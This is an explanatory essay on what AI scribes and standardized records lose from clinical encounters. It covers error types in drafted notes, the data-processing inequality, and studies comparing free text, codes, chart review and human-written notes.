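# What is lost when AI systems rewrite human observations into standardized records

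## How an observation becomes a standardized record

A medical record is a health service's account of a patient's care. It holds notes on each encounter (a visit, call or interview), test results, treatment orders, and codes for diagnoses. Most services now keep it in an electronic health record (EHR), the software and files that replaced paper folders. Clinicians used to handwrite, type or dictate the notes themselves. A growing number now use an AI scribe, software that captures the conversation in the room and drafts the note with a language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Social workers and police officers have begun to use similar tools for case files and incident reports.

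A standardized record is made in stages. People talk about something that happened, and software turns the talk into a transcript and the transcript into a draft, which a clinician edits and signs. Coders or other software then reduce the signed note to codes, and other tools condense old notes and codes into summaries. Kuhn (2026) points out in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that every stage after the audio recording works from the previous stage's output and has no access to the encounter. A detail lost early stays lost unless somebody who was in the room puts it back.

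### Why records follow a standard form

Standard forms are much older than AI, and there are good reasons for them. In *Current State of Clinical Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, a talk to a US National Academies workshop, Rosenbloom lists the pressures behind documentation: clinicians need to communicate with each other, justify payment, satisfy regulators and leave a legal record, and hospitals want data for teaching and quality checks. If every note puts allergies in the same place, a night nurse who has never met the patient knows where to look for them. A completed field also helps a doctor answer a complaint more reliably than memory would.

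The other big reason to standardize records is to compare them. *Language, Structure, and Reuse in the Electronic Health Record* (Roberts, 2017) describes Thomas Willis, a seventeenth-century physician who kept exact diaries of diseases so that he could compare cases. Willis had to leaf through pages to do this, but a computer can sort tens of thousands of records if clinicians have entered the same thing in the same way.

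Structure can also improve notes, at least as documents. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality* (2022) compared outpatient notes from several centres and found quality scores 20% higher with structured recording, probably because the form reminds people of what they would otherwise forget. Eight of the eleven elements improved significantly, but the physical examination and the plan of care barely changed. The scoring instrument rates only the note itself, so a higher score does not show that the note describes the visit more accurately.

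A structured record loses whatever its form has no place for. Rosenbloom, Denny and colleagues (2011), in *Data from clinical notes*, described a tension between structured documentation, which yields reusable data, and expressivity, the freedom to tell a particular patient's story, which clinicians value. Roberts gives "a few months ago" and "more or less resolved" as examples of phrases that fit badly into fields. Diagnosis codes are even more restrictive. A code in the US version of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, has at most seven characters and places the patient in a group rather than describing the patient. Roberts also cites the review by Rosenbloom and colleagues for the finding, from only a few studies, that prose can be more accurate and reliable than structured entry. People under time pressure also do not always fill in forms carefully. *Exploring Physicians'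 Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* (2025) describes clicking quickly through fields as one workaround, and suggests that this may explain why physicians distrust some of the standardized data in their own system.

Rosenbloom and colleagues recommended letting clinicians who needed reusable data choose between entering it in structured form and writing prose from which software would extract it afterwards. An AI scribe seems to take the second option further, since the clinician just talks and the software does the structuring. But in the 2011 proposal the clinician's own prose stayed in the record, where anyone who doubted the extracted data could read it, whereas a scribe's software produces the prose as well.

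### How many clinicians use AI scribes

Surveys differ on how many UK general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025. It found that 40% were using a scribe and another 23% had used one before. Current users ran it in 60% of their consultations on average. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025 and found that 14% were using one.

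A month of growth cannot explain a gap of that size. Neither sample was random. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company that paid each GP £20, and their respondents were younger and more often male than the real workforce. Weighting the answers by sex and role moved the figure to 43%, further from the other survey's, but this weighting cannot correct for an interest in new software. Blease and colleagues used an online network for doctors and warn that their sample may over-represent the digitally engaged, which should have raised their figure. As a rough check, Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI of any kind. So 40% looks like the high end for 2025, though use has probably grown since.

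The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 28% of US physicians were using AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes early in 2026, up from 21% in 2024. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of hospitals that run Epic, a widely used EHR, had adopted ambient AI tools. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* dates that figure to June 2025. Many doctors at a hospital that has adopted a tool may still not use it.

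### What reaches the transcript

In this invented example, a man of 58 sees his family doctor about chest pain, and his wife comes along. He says the pain began "a few weeks ago, maybe a bit more", about when he moved a sofa, and that his jaw aches when it comes on. His wife disagrees about the sofa, saying he was already stopping halfway up the stairs before they moved it. He shrugs. He holds a fist against his breastbone while he describes the pain. The doctor presses on his ribs without a word, and he winces. The doctor tells them it is probably a strained muscle, but angina (pain from a heart short of blood) is still possible, so he should come back on Thursday for an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

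A phone or computer on the desk picks up the sound, measures the signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Speech recognition software then works out which words most probably produced them. When speech is fast, accented or overlapping, several word sequences may fit, and the software picks one. Kuhn cites evidence that speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients in home-health visits.

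The software must also decide who said what, a step that engineers call diarization. Errors at this step attribute words to the wrong speaker, so a doctor's question can be recorded as a patient's complaint. A third person in the room makes this harder. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) tried six products and rated two of them poor with multiple speakers. In the invented visit, the software could attribute the wife's remark about the stairs to her husband. The transcript would still include the fact, but it would hide the couple's disagreement by showing one man giving a slightly muddled history.

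A record made from audio alone omits whatever made no sound, including the fist, the wince and the doctor's unspoken reason for taking the jaw seriously or not. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) notes that audio also cannot confirm the name or quantity on a medicine packet. Doctors can capture some of what would be lost by describing the examination aloud. In Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, calls this "a little weird" for anyone new to it.

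*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes between content in a clinician's note that appears in the transcript and content that does not. The clinician gets the second kind from watching and handling the patient, from measurement, from the chart or from judgement. A test that compares a draft only with the transcript cannot detect the loss of that content.

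### What the draft does to it

A language model receives the transcript and instructions for the kind of note to produce. The usual format is SOAP: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the examination and tests show), Assessment (what the clinician thinks is going on) and Plan. The model writes the note piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation based on the transcript, the instructions and patterns in its training data. Some scribes use general-purpose models. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) describes a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built in-house from speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nearly all of the six products in the comparison above produced a SOAP note within a minute of the end of a 15-minute visit.

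The SOAP format organizes a note by sorting information under headings, including one for the patient's account and another for the clinician's judgement. It has no heading for the objections of a wife who disputes both, though a human writer could easily include them under Subjective.

Suppose the software produces this draft for the invented visit: "Three-week history of chest pain after lifting furniture. No shortness of breath. Musculoskeletal chest pain. ECG performed." The draft has several faults when compared with its source, the audio or transcript from which the software made it, although it reads well and a busy doctor might have written something similar.

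The jaw ache and the wife's account are both **omissions**, meaning things established in the source that the record leaves out. The fist on the breastbone is also missing from the record, but it was never in the source, so a count of omissions would not include it.

"No shortness of breath" is an **invention** because nobody asked about the symptom and the source does not support the statement. Many papers call this a hallucination.

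In the record, "A few weeks ago, maybe a bit more" has become three weeks, a probable muscle strain has become a plain diagnosis, and the ECG planned for Thursday has already taken place. These are cases of **hardening**, recording something doubtful, planned or optional as settled or done. Hardening usually removes a hedge, a word or phrase that marks doubt, such as "probably" or "still possible". Unlike invention, it starts from something real. Kuhn lists overstated certainty and the overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns among the known faults of drafts, and a sofa followed by chest pain is a very familiar pattern.

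The jaw ache is an **anomaly**, a detail that does not fit the expected picture of the case. Pulled chest muscles do not normally make the jaw ache, but angina often does. The wife's objection is a **dissenting detail**, a disagreement with the main account. Either detail would give a later reader a reason to doubt the diagnosis, but both are easy to drop from a summary because the account is more coherent without them.

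Physicians found faults of these kinds in real drafts during a pilot at the University of California, Davis. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's, and a conditional instruction about continuing a medicine shortened to "take for one month". How often such errors occur is disputed. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in measuring method alone could explain why published audits report different rates.

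The Davis pilot counted a missing detail as an omission if the physician would have included it when writing the note unaided. By that definition, the missing jaw ache is an error only if this doctor would have written it down.

### Signature, codes and summaries

The draft becomes part of the record when the clinician signs it, and the clinician is responsible for every word. This is the only stage at which someone who was present can correct the draft's errors and omissions. In the invented visit, the doctor, who is running late, changes "ECG performed" to "ECG Thursday", adds "tender over ribs" and signs. Both changes are correct, but the tenderness supports a diagnosis of muscle strain, and the draft had already lost the two details against it. The signed note therefore makes a stronger case for muscle strain than the visit did.

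In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. The percentage alone doesn't show whether a lightly edited draft was good or was just read quickly. *Ambient scribes in general practice* (Ladds, Barry and colleagues, 2026), an opinion piece by Oxford researchers, argues that writing the note is when a doctor puts events in order, puts doubt into words and notices what the patient has not said. Someone who only checks a finished text may skip that work.

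After the visit, a human coder or a program reads the note and assigns codes for the insurance claim. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, tools that suggest codes for a human to review are already widely used, and newer ones may assign codes on their own. Coding rules cover uncertain diagnoses, but a coder can apply those rules only if the note still records the uncertainty. Here the signed note states the diagnosis without any doubt, so musculoskeletal chest pain goes on the man's problem list. Ladds and colleagues describe a similar fictional case, in which a doctor only suggests endometriosis or fibroids, yet both appear among the patient's coded problems.

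The last step is summarizing the chart. In the AMA survey, 28% of physicians used AI to generate summaries of patients' charts. A year later, a summary of this man's chart might contain only the line "Previous musculoskeletal chest pain after lifting," which is faithful to the signed note.

### Who reads the record afterwards

Suppose the man arrives at an emergency department two months later with worse pain. The clinician on duty reads the summary first, and perhaps nothing else. If the man turns out to have had angina all along, a safety reviewer will want to know whether the family doctor considered it and what evidence the doctor had at the time. The man's lawyers may ask the same in court, where his wife's remark about the stairs would matter a great deal. An insurer's auditor checks only whether the note supports the codes on the claim.

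Some of these readers could settle the matter by checking the source, if it still exists. GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. Where vendors or hospitals do keep them, Kuhn expects they may become relevant in litigation.

Researchers study thousands of records at a time, mostly through the codes, and would count this man as a case of muscle strain. They sometimes study the wording too. Roberts describes a study of clinic notes on outpatients who later died by suicide, in which the clinicians' language had grown more distant, with changes such as more third-person pronouns. The clinicians probably didn't know they were recording this. If a language model drafted the notes, such a study would measure the model's choice of pronouns rather than the clinicians'.

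## What later checks need from a record

Later readers of the chest-pain note, such as the emergency doctor and the safety reviewer, may have no other source. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, puts an upper limit on what these readers can find out, whether a person or a program rewrote the note. Finding out how much a particular rewriting loses, and whether anyone would have used the missing part, requires looking at how people have caught errors in practice, because the limit doesn't settle either question.

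### The data-processing inequality

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, explains the basic quantities with a game in which a player guesses the suit of a playing card. The four suits are equally likely, so the player starts with two bits of uncertainty (one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss). If the dealer reveals that the card is red, two suits remain, which is one bit of uncertainty, so the colour carried one bit of information about the suit. The number on the card would carry none, because every suit has the same numbers.

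Mutual information is this drop in uncertainty. For an event E and a source S,

I(E; S) = H(E) − H(E|S),

where H(E) is the uncertainty about the event beforehand and H(E|S) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has the source. Now suppose that software makes a record R from the source and nothing else. The data-processing inequality is

I(E; R) ≤ I(E; S).

A checker who sees only the rewritten record cannot learn more about the event than the source contained. The same limit applies to a summary of the record, so repeated rewriting can reduce the information about the event but cannot increase it.

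The proof is short. Imagine someone who holds both the source and the record. One can add up what this person knows about the event in either order, starting with the source or starting with the record:

I(E; S) + I(E; R|S) = I(E; R) + I(E; S|R).

The second term on the left is what the record adds for someone who already has the source. It is zero because the software produced the record from the source alone. That leaves I(E; S) = I(E; R) + I(E; S|R). The last term is what someone who has read the record could still learn from the source. It cannot be negative, and it equals the information lost in the rewriting.

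According to *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017), a record loses nothing relevant to a question if its reader would arrive at the same probabilities as a reader of the source. Statisticians call such a record a sufficient statistic. It can be far shorter than its source, as long as everything it drops is irrelevant to the question. But different readers have different questions. An auditor who wants to know whether the doctor planned an ECG could learn as much from the signed note of the chest-pain visit as from the audio. Someone who wants to know whether the man had angina could not, since the note omits the jaw ache and the wife's account. The drafting software has to drop details before anyone knows which of these questions will come up.

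The inequality still applies when a language model has medical knowledge. That knowledge may help the model guess a muffled word, but a guess based on patients in general adds no information about this patient that the source lacked. New information does enter if the software also reads the patient's old chart, or if the doctor corrects the draft from memory. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* limits the claim to cases without "additional information sources". The inequality also cannot be used to rank AI-written notes against human ones, because a doctor who writes the note unaided works from a different source, which includes the fist on the breastbone but probably lacks some of what the microphone caught.

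### A muffled drug name

A second invented example quantifies the loss. A doctor prescribes one of two drugs with similar names, but the recording is muffled when the doctor says the name. Of the patients who get one of these drugs, 98% get the common one and 2% get the rare one. The muffled sound is ten times as likely to occur if the doctor said the rare drug's name as if the doctor said the common drug's name.

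The odds of the rare drug before listening are 2 to 98. Multiplying by ten gives 20 to 98, so the probability of the rare drug is 20/118, or about 17%. Software that writes the most likely reading will write the common drug every time this sound occurs. This is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible, because the common drug is correct in about five cases out of six. However, the resulting note looks just like one from a perfectly clear recording.

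Suppose 100 of these prescriptions are for the rare drug and 4,900 are for the common one. Suppose also that the muffled sound occurs in half of the rare cases and one in twenty of the common ones, which keeps the ratio at ten to one, and that every other recording is clear. This gives 295 muffled recordings, 50 for the rare drug and 245 for the common one. The software writes the common drug in all 295 notes and is wrong in 50.

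A reviewer with the recordings knows which 295 patients to call, but one with only the notes has 4,950 that name the common drug and no way to tell which 1% are wrong. On these assumptions, the recordings carry about 0.10 bits per prescription about which drug the doctor chose, and the notes carry about 0.06. Writing "name unclear, probably the common drug" in the 295 doubtful notes would correct no errors, but it would make the notes a sufficient statistic, meaning they would carry as much information about the doctor's choice as the recordings do.

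The doctor may spot the wrong name before signing. A human typist working from the same tape might also write the common drug without comment, so the loss comes from forcing a single answer, not from AI itself.

### What standardization gives a checker

A prescription is usually recorded outside the note as well. The EHR holds the order and the pharmacy has a record of what it dispensed, so a note with the wrong drug would contradict both. Other entries may well contain a fact that one entry has lost, but they help only if they come from separate sources. If software fills in the medication list from the mistaken note, the two will match even though both are wrong.

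A deeper objection is that the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages. An encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to any real reader.

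Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. They write H_V(Y|X) for the lowest average error that any method in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. The usable information is the improvement over predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, this quantity is mutual information. If V is limited, processing the data can increase the quantity, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes that description on the grounds that processing makes existing information easier to use but creates none. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the inequality applies to mutual information, which is not the quantity that increases.

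*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. The order of the data matters. Language models learn better from English text in its normal order than from reversed text, although classical theory assigns both the same information. The paper is about choosing training data for AI and does not study medical records, but a safety reviewer with ten minutes per case is also a limited observer.

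Such a reviewer will probably learn more from half a page under familiar headings than from fifteen minutes of overlapping talk. Leaving out small talk and false starts also removes noise, and comparable records help anyone who has to count cases, such as someone looking for a drug that harms one patient in a thousand. For these purposes, standardization can help checkers find more in practice, even though it reduces the most they could find in principle.

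More time or better software can extract more from a messy source, but neither can recover the jaw ache from a note that omits it. This is a strong reason to keep the source alongside the record where the rules allow it, since people can then search the standardized version and check the source for anything it left out.

### Free text, codes and chart review

The studies that follow show what detection has depended on when people wrote the notes and made the reports. None of them tests AI-written notes, so any conclusion about AI scribes is an inference.

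The most direct comparison of prose with codes comes from surgery. Researchers studied 2,974 patients who had operations at six US Veterans Health Administration hospitals between 1999 and 2006. Reviewers in a quality programme had already read these patients' records and established which complications each patient had. The researchers then tried to find the same complications automatically, using a program that searched the records' free text and, separately, the Patient Safety Indicators, a US government agency's rules for finding signs of harm in the codes that hospitals assign at discharge.

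| Complication after surgery | Share of cases found in free text | Share found from discharge codes |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure needing dialysis | 82% | 38% |
| Blood clots in veins or lungs | 59% | 46% |
| Pneumonia | 64% | 5% |
| Sepsis | 89% | 34% |
| Heart attack | 91% | 89% |

The text search found far more cases of pneumonia, sepsis and kidney failure than billing codes did. The two methods found heart attacks equally well, and their margins of error overlapped for blood clots. Both rarely flagged patients who had no complication, though the text search did so somewhat more often. *Artificial intelligence for surgical data management and decision support*, a later overview, describes text analysis as more sensitive than billing codes with no loss of specificity, which is slightly more favorable than these results. The technique has since improved. *Development of an artificial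 intelligence algorithm for automated detection* reports a tool that finds bleeding, strokes and other complications of heart procedures in patients' files with close to 100% sensitivity and specificity. Staff in this field do not register every complication by hand.

These results are strong evidence against relying on codes alone, but weaker evidence that odd details are valuable. A program that searches for pneumonia looks for ordinary statements, so it would presumably work as well on a tidy AI draft that mentioned the pneumonia as on a rambling human note.

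Human reviewers depend more on things that look out of place. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from October 2004, at three large US hospitals with well-developed safety programmes: the hospitals' own voluntary reporting, the Patient Safety Indicators, and a structured chart review. In the chart review, nurses or pharmacists look for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they read further to see whether care had harmed the patient, and a physician makes the final check.

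The three methods together detected 393 adverse events: 354 by chart review, 35 by the code-based indicators and four by voluntary reports. These figures add up to the total, so either no two methods detected the same event or the total counts some events twice. At one hospital, a separate team reviewed everything available on each patient, and Classen and colleagues used that review to estimate the share of harmed patients each method identified. Chart review identified 94.9% of them, the indicators 5.8% and voluntary reporting none.

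A broader scheme from Utah and Missouri, which used more codes, found 46.6% of the harmed patients at the same hospital but wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients. The indicators' low score therefore partly reflects which codes they included. The more serious limitation is that every method, including the detailed review, relied on documentation, so none could detect harm that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues call their counts a minimum for this reason.

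A trigger is an anomaly that someone has put on a checklist. AI scribes do not write the parts of the EHR that hold test results and antidote orders, so those triggers would still work if clinicians produced notes differently. The change might affect the next step, when the reviewer reads the notes to find out what happened, because a note that presents only one explanation gives the reviewer less information.

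### Traces of clinicians' worry

Records also contain information that nobody meant to write. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each test, they compared how well the result predicted survival with how well the timing of the order did (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind).

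Agniel and colleagues found that whether a doctor had ordered a test, regardless of the result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and the timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived for three years, compared with 93.0% of patients with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill, so the time of the order is evidence of a concern that a normal result doesn't show. Agniel and colleagues suggest that the timing of tests may reveal more about what clinicians were thinking than the diagnoses they record.

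The summary "white cell count normal" would be accurate but would lose this signal. The study is also good evidence for standardization, because Agniel and colleagues could compare nearly nine million observations only because each one had a standard test code, a number and a time. However, they predicted deaths across a population, which is quite different from catching an error in one patient's care.

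Nurses leave similar traces. They often sense that a patient is getting worse before routine measurements show it, according to the systematic review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015). On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that the EHR has no equally visible equivalent, and that colleagues rarely look at the comments nurses add to observation charts.

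The CONCERN early warning system tries to infer nurses' worry from how often and when they record observations, on the theory that they check more often on patients who trouble them. It gives the whole care team an hourly risk score. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* describes a trial covering 60,893 hospital encounters on 74 units in two health systems, with the system used in about half of the encounters. The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system, and stays were 11.2% shorter. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients were also roughly 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care with the system, which fits the idea that staff acted sooner.

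The trial randomized whole units, so the comparison is fair, but staff received a dashboard and training as well as a score, and any of these could have contributed. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the value of the charting pattern. They predicted deaths and cardiac arrests twelve hours ahead in 63,285 intensive care admissions. Patients who later deteriorated averaged 37.5 heart-rate entries, compared with 24.7 for the others.

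Wan and colleagues scored each model by its F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. A standard score based on vital signs reached 0.16, the frequency of nurses' entries alone reached 0.19, and the two together reached 0.25. The charting pattern therefore adds information that the vital signs lack, but even the combined model found only 28% of the patients who deteriorated, and about three in four of its alarms were false. Some of the extra entries may also reflect a doctor's orders rather than a nurse's unease.

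CONCERN depends on nurses deciding for themselves when to chart. If software began to enter observations at regular intervals, the recorded values might be more complete, but their timing would no longer reveal a nurse's concern. The number of written nursing notes did not differ between the two groups in Wan and colleagues' data.

### What the coded fields missed about paroxetine

In at least one documented case, narrative details revealed a pattern of harm that the standardized fields had obscured. Doctors and other health professionals in the UK report suspected side effects of medicines to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), through the Yellow Card scheme. Agency staff enter each report in a database, with coded fields and some free text. For *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users*, Medawar and Herxheimer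 (2003) obtained reports from 1990 to 2002 about paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in Britain as Seroxat.

Medawar and Herxheimer had already read more than two thousand emails and online posts from people who had taken the drug. These accounts suggested that thoughts of violence or self-harm arose when the dose changed and during withdrawal, as well as at the start of treatment. They then went through the 91 professional reports of suicidal behaviour with this idea in mind.

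Only 34 of the 91 reports had an entry in the field for the time between starting the drug and the reaction. In ten others, the field was blank but the free text gave the timing. In eleven reports, the text linked the behaviour to a higher dose but the codes did not, and 16 reports linked suicidal thoughts to withdrawal. One report had a coded onset of 181 days, but the text explained that the patient had died four days after abruptly stopping the drug. The code correctly counted the days since the first dose, but the relevant event was stopping the drug. Medawar and Herxheimer concluded that at least half of the 91 reports involved a change in the amount of drug in the body, and that earlier analysis had missed this.

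Standard vocabulary had hidden another symptom. Patients coming off paroxetine often described electric shocks in the head, which the database filed under "paraesthesia", the medical term for tingling and similar sensations. In 1993 the regulator published a note on the first 78 reports of withdrawal problems, listing insomnia, tremor and confusion among the symptoms. Medawar and Herxheimer found five mentions of electric shock sensations in the first 78 reports they had received, more than for any of those three symptoms.

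The regulator rejected much of the criticism. In its reply, the MHRA (2004) said it had noticed a possible link between this class of antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in the early 1990s, and that voluntary reports could not confirm such a link, especially when the illness itself can cause the same behaviour. The objection is fair, because Medawar and Herxheimer had no comparison group and knew what they were looking for. They found a pattern worth investigating, particularly the connection with dose changes, but did not prove that the drug was responsible.

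The reply also makes a good practical case for codes. The database held about half a million reports and gained around 60,000 a year, too many for anyone to spot a recurring reaction by reading the cards one at a time. Different people describe the same reaction in different words, and standard terms group their reports so that analysts can notice when it keeps recurring.

The MHRA conceded that the database had calculated some onset times automatically from the start of treatment, and that staff had not always removed these figures when they were misleading. It also agreed that "paraesthesia" did not accurately describe an electric shock, and said it would ask the organization that maintains the international dictionary of reaction terms for a different mapping. Its staff could still check what reporters had written, because the system kept an electronic image of each card.

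## Notes written before AI, compared with recordings and earlier notes

When a code in the Yellow Card database looked wrong, the regulator's staff could check an image of the original report. Doctors' notes usually can't be checked this way, because most consultations aren't recorded. Researchers studying the accuracy of these notes have had to sit in on consultations or record them, then compare the notes with what they saw and heard. These comparisons provide the baseline for AI scribes, since the realistic alternative to an AI-drafted note is one written by a person.

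Other researchers have compared notes with earlier ones to measure how much text clinicians reuse. Software can do this for millions of notes, but the comparison cannot show whether the reused text is true.

### Examinations that observers did not see

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) followed nine resident physicians (licensed doctors still training in a specialty) through 180 encounters in two US emergency departments. Observers made audio recordings and ticked off each step of the examination on a checklist. The researchers then checked two parts of the finished notes, the physical examination and the review of systems (questions about symptoms in up to 14 body systems, such as the skin and the lungs).

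The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems documented in the symptom reviews, and the observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented examinations. The figure for symptom reviews is lower because in 97 of 177 notes the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, which Berdahl and colleagues counted as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. Among the systems that doctors listed individually, the recordings confirmed 54.2%, close to the figure for examinations.

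The scoring was otherwise fairly generous. If a symptom could belong to more than one system, the researchers chose the one that favoured the doctor. They left out statements that an observer could not check, such as "respirations unlabored". They counted a system as confirmed if the doctor had covered it at all, even if the recorded finding was wrong. The doctors believed the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, so they had no special reason to write careful notes. However, a senior physician also signed each note, and the observers may have missed anything this physician examined separately.

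The unsupported examinations were mostly of body parts that had little to do with the patient's complaint. This table shows how many of the documented examinations the observers did not see.

| Reason for the visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
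| Abdominal or genitourinary problem | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

This is reassuring for an emergency doctor reading the note to learn about the chest pain, because the most important examination probably happened. It is worse for a safety reviewer who wants to know whether anyone could have spotted a second problem, because a false "normal" suggests that somebody looked and found nothing. A blank would have shown that nobody had documented looking.

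Human scribes helped to write nearly all the notes at one of the two hospitals and none at the other. The same doctors worked at both, and their notes were about equally accurate. Observers confirmed 53.6% of the examinations recorded in notes written with a scribe and 52.8% in the rest, though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. In a 2008 survey, more than half of the physicians admitted to questionable practices, such as recording information they had not personally obtained, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011).

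### What patients and doctors said that the notes left out

Saul Weiner and colleagues (2020) controlled the patients' stories by having eight actors play four scripted cases. Hidden recorders captured the actors' visits to 36 physicians. Michael Weiner and colleagues (2024) later reported that, across the study's 105 visits, the notes omitted 455 findings, about four per visit, and falsely documented 181, nearly two per visit.

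Michael Weiner and colleagues filmed 49 real visits to 11 primary care clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Regenstrief Institute's *Study finds that issues patients raise during medical appointments often don't appear* (2024) highlights that 92% of notes included the issues clinicians had brought up, but only 45% included those patients had brought up. These figures cover only psychosocial issues, such as a patient's trouble affording food. For biomedical issues, the gap was smaller but both rates were lower, at 49% and 31%.

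The percentages are also shares of notes, not of issues. The reviewers marked a note down if it omitted any aspect of the encounter, so the 31% does not mean that 69% of patients' medical complaints went unrecorded. Some omissions were probably reasonable. The researchers suggest that the person writing the note may have forgotten a problem or failed to recognize it, but may also have put something else first or believed that someone had already dealt with it.

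Nearly half of these notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The same reviewers still rated the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, and rated them highest for being comprehensible and internally consistent. A later reader without the transcript could judge only those last two qualities.

On hospital ward rounds the speaker and the writer are often different people, because a senior surgeon leads the discussion and the most junior doctor usually takes the notes. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward-round encounters at two Australian hospitals and divided the conversations into separate points. Clinicians rated a point as major if leaving it out of the notes would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge. Of 1,230 major points, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly,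 omitted 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%. (The abstract describes 32.4% as omitted, but that figure includes the contradicted points.)

The contradictions are few, but some are serious. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the note recorded that the patient denied nausea or vomiting and was feeling well. In another case, a doctor wanted to remove a urinary catheter because of the infection risk, but the instruction in the note was to leave it in.

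Treloar and colleagues counted spoken reasoning, as opposed to the final decision, among the minor points, and the notes omitted 40.6% of all minor points. Leaving out the reasoning may do no harm on the next shift, but someone reviewing the case after a bad outcome may be interested mainly in that reasoning, because it shows which alternatives the surgeons considered.

The interns' accuracy on major points ranged from 35.5% to 88.9%, and those further into their training year did no better. Whether an AI scribe improves on an intern's notes could therefore depend on the intern. One doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* (2023), a survey of hospital staff, complained that juniors miss "much of the subtle detail" that a senior doctor could have recorded at the bedside.

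Doctors also deal with uncertainty by telling patients what to do if they don't get better, which GPs call safety-netting. *Factors affecting the documentation of spoken safety-netting advice in routine GP consultations* (2021) examined 295 recorded consultations. The doctors gave such advice in 192 of them but documented it in only 90. By contrast, they documented 87.8% of the patients' 516 problems. Only five consultations had notes containing advice that could not be heard in the recording.

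*Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (2026) found safety-netting advice in 34 of 53 notes (64.2%). Of the patients who had received the advice, 69.1% remembered it, but 37.1% of those whose recordings contained none also reported receiving it. If a patient and a note disagree about whether advice was given, neither is reliable enough to settle the matter without the recording.

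An older comparison with audio recordings, reported in the systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009), also found many more omissions than false entries. The notes captured 31% of the smoking advice and 29% of the alcohol counselling that doctors gave, but almost never included advice that doctors had not given. Doctors have to remember to write down counselling, whereas a template can fill in a whole examination. This may be why false entries were so much more common in the emergency notes.

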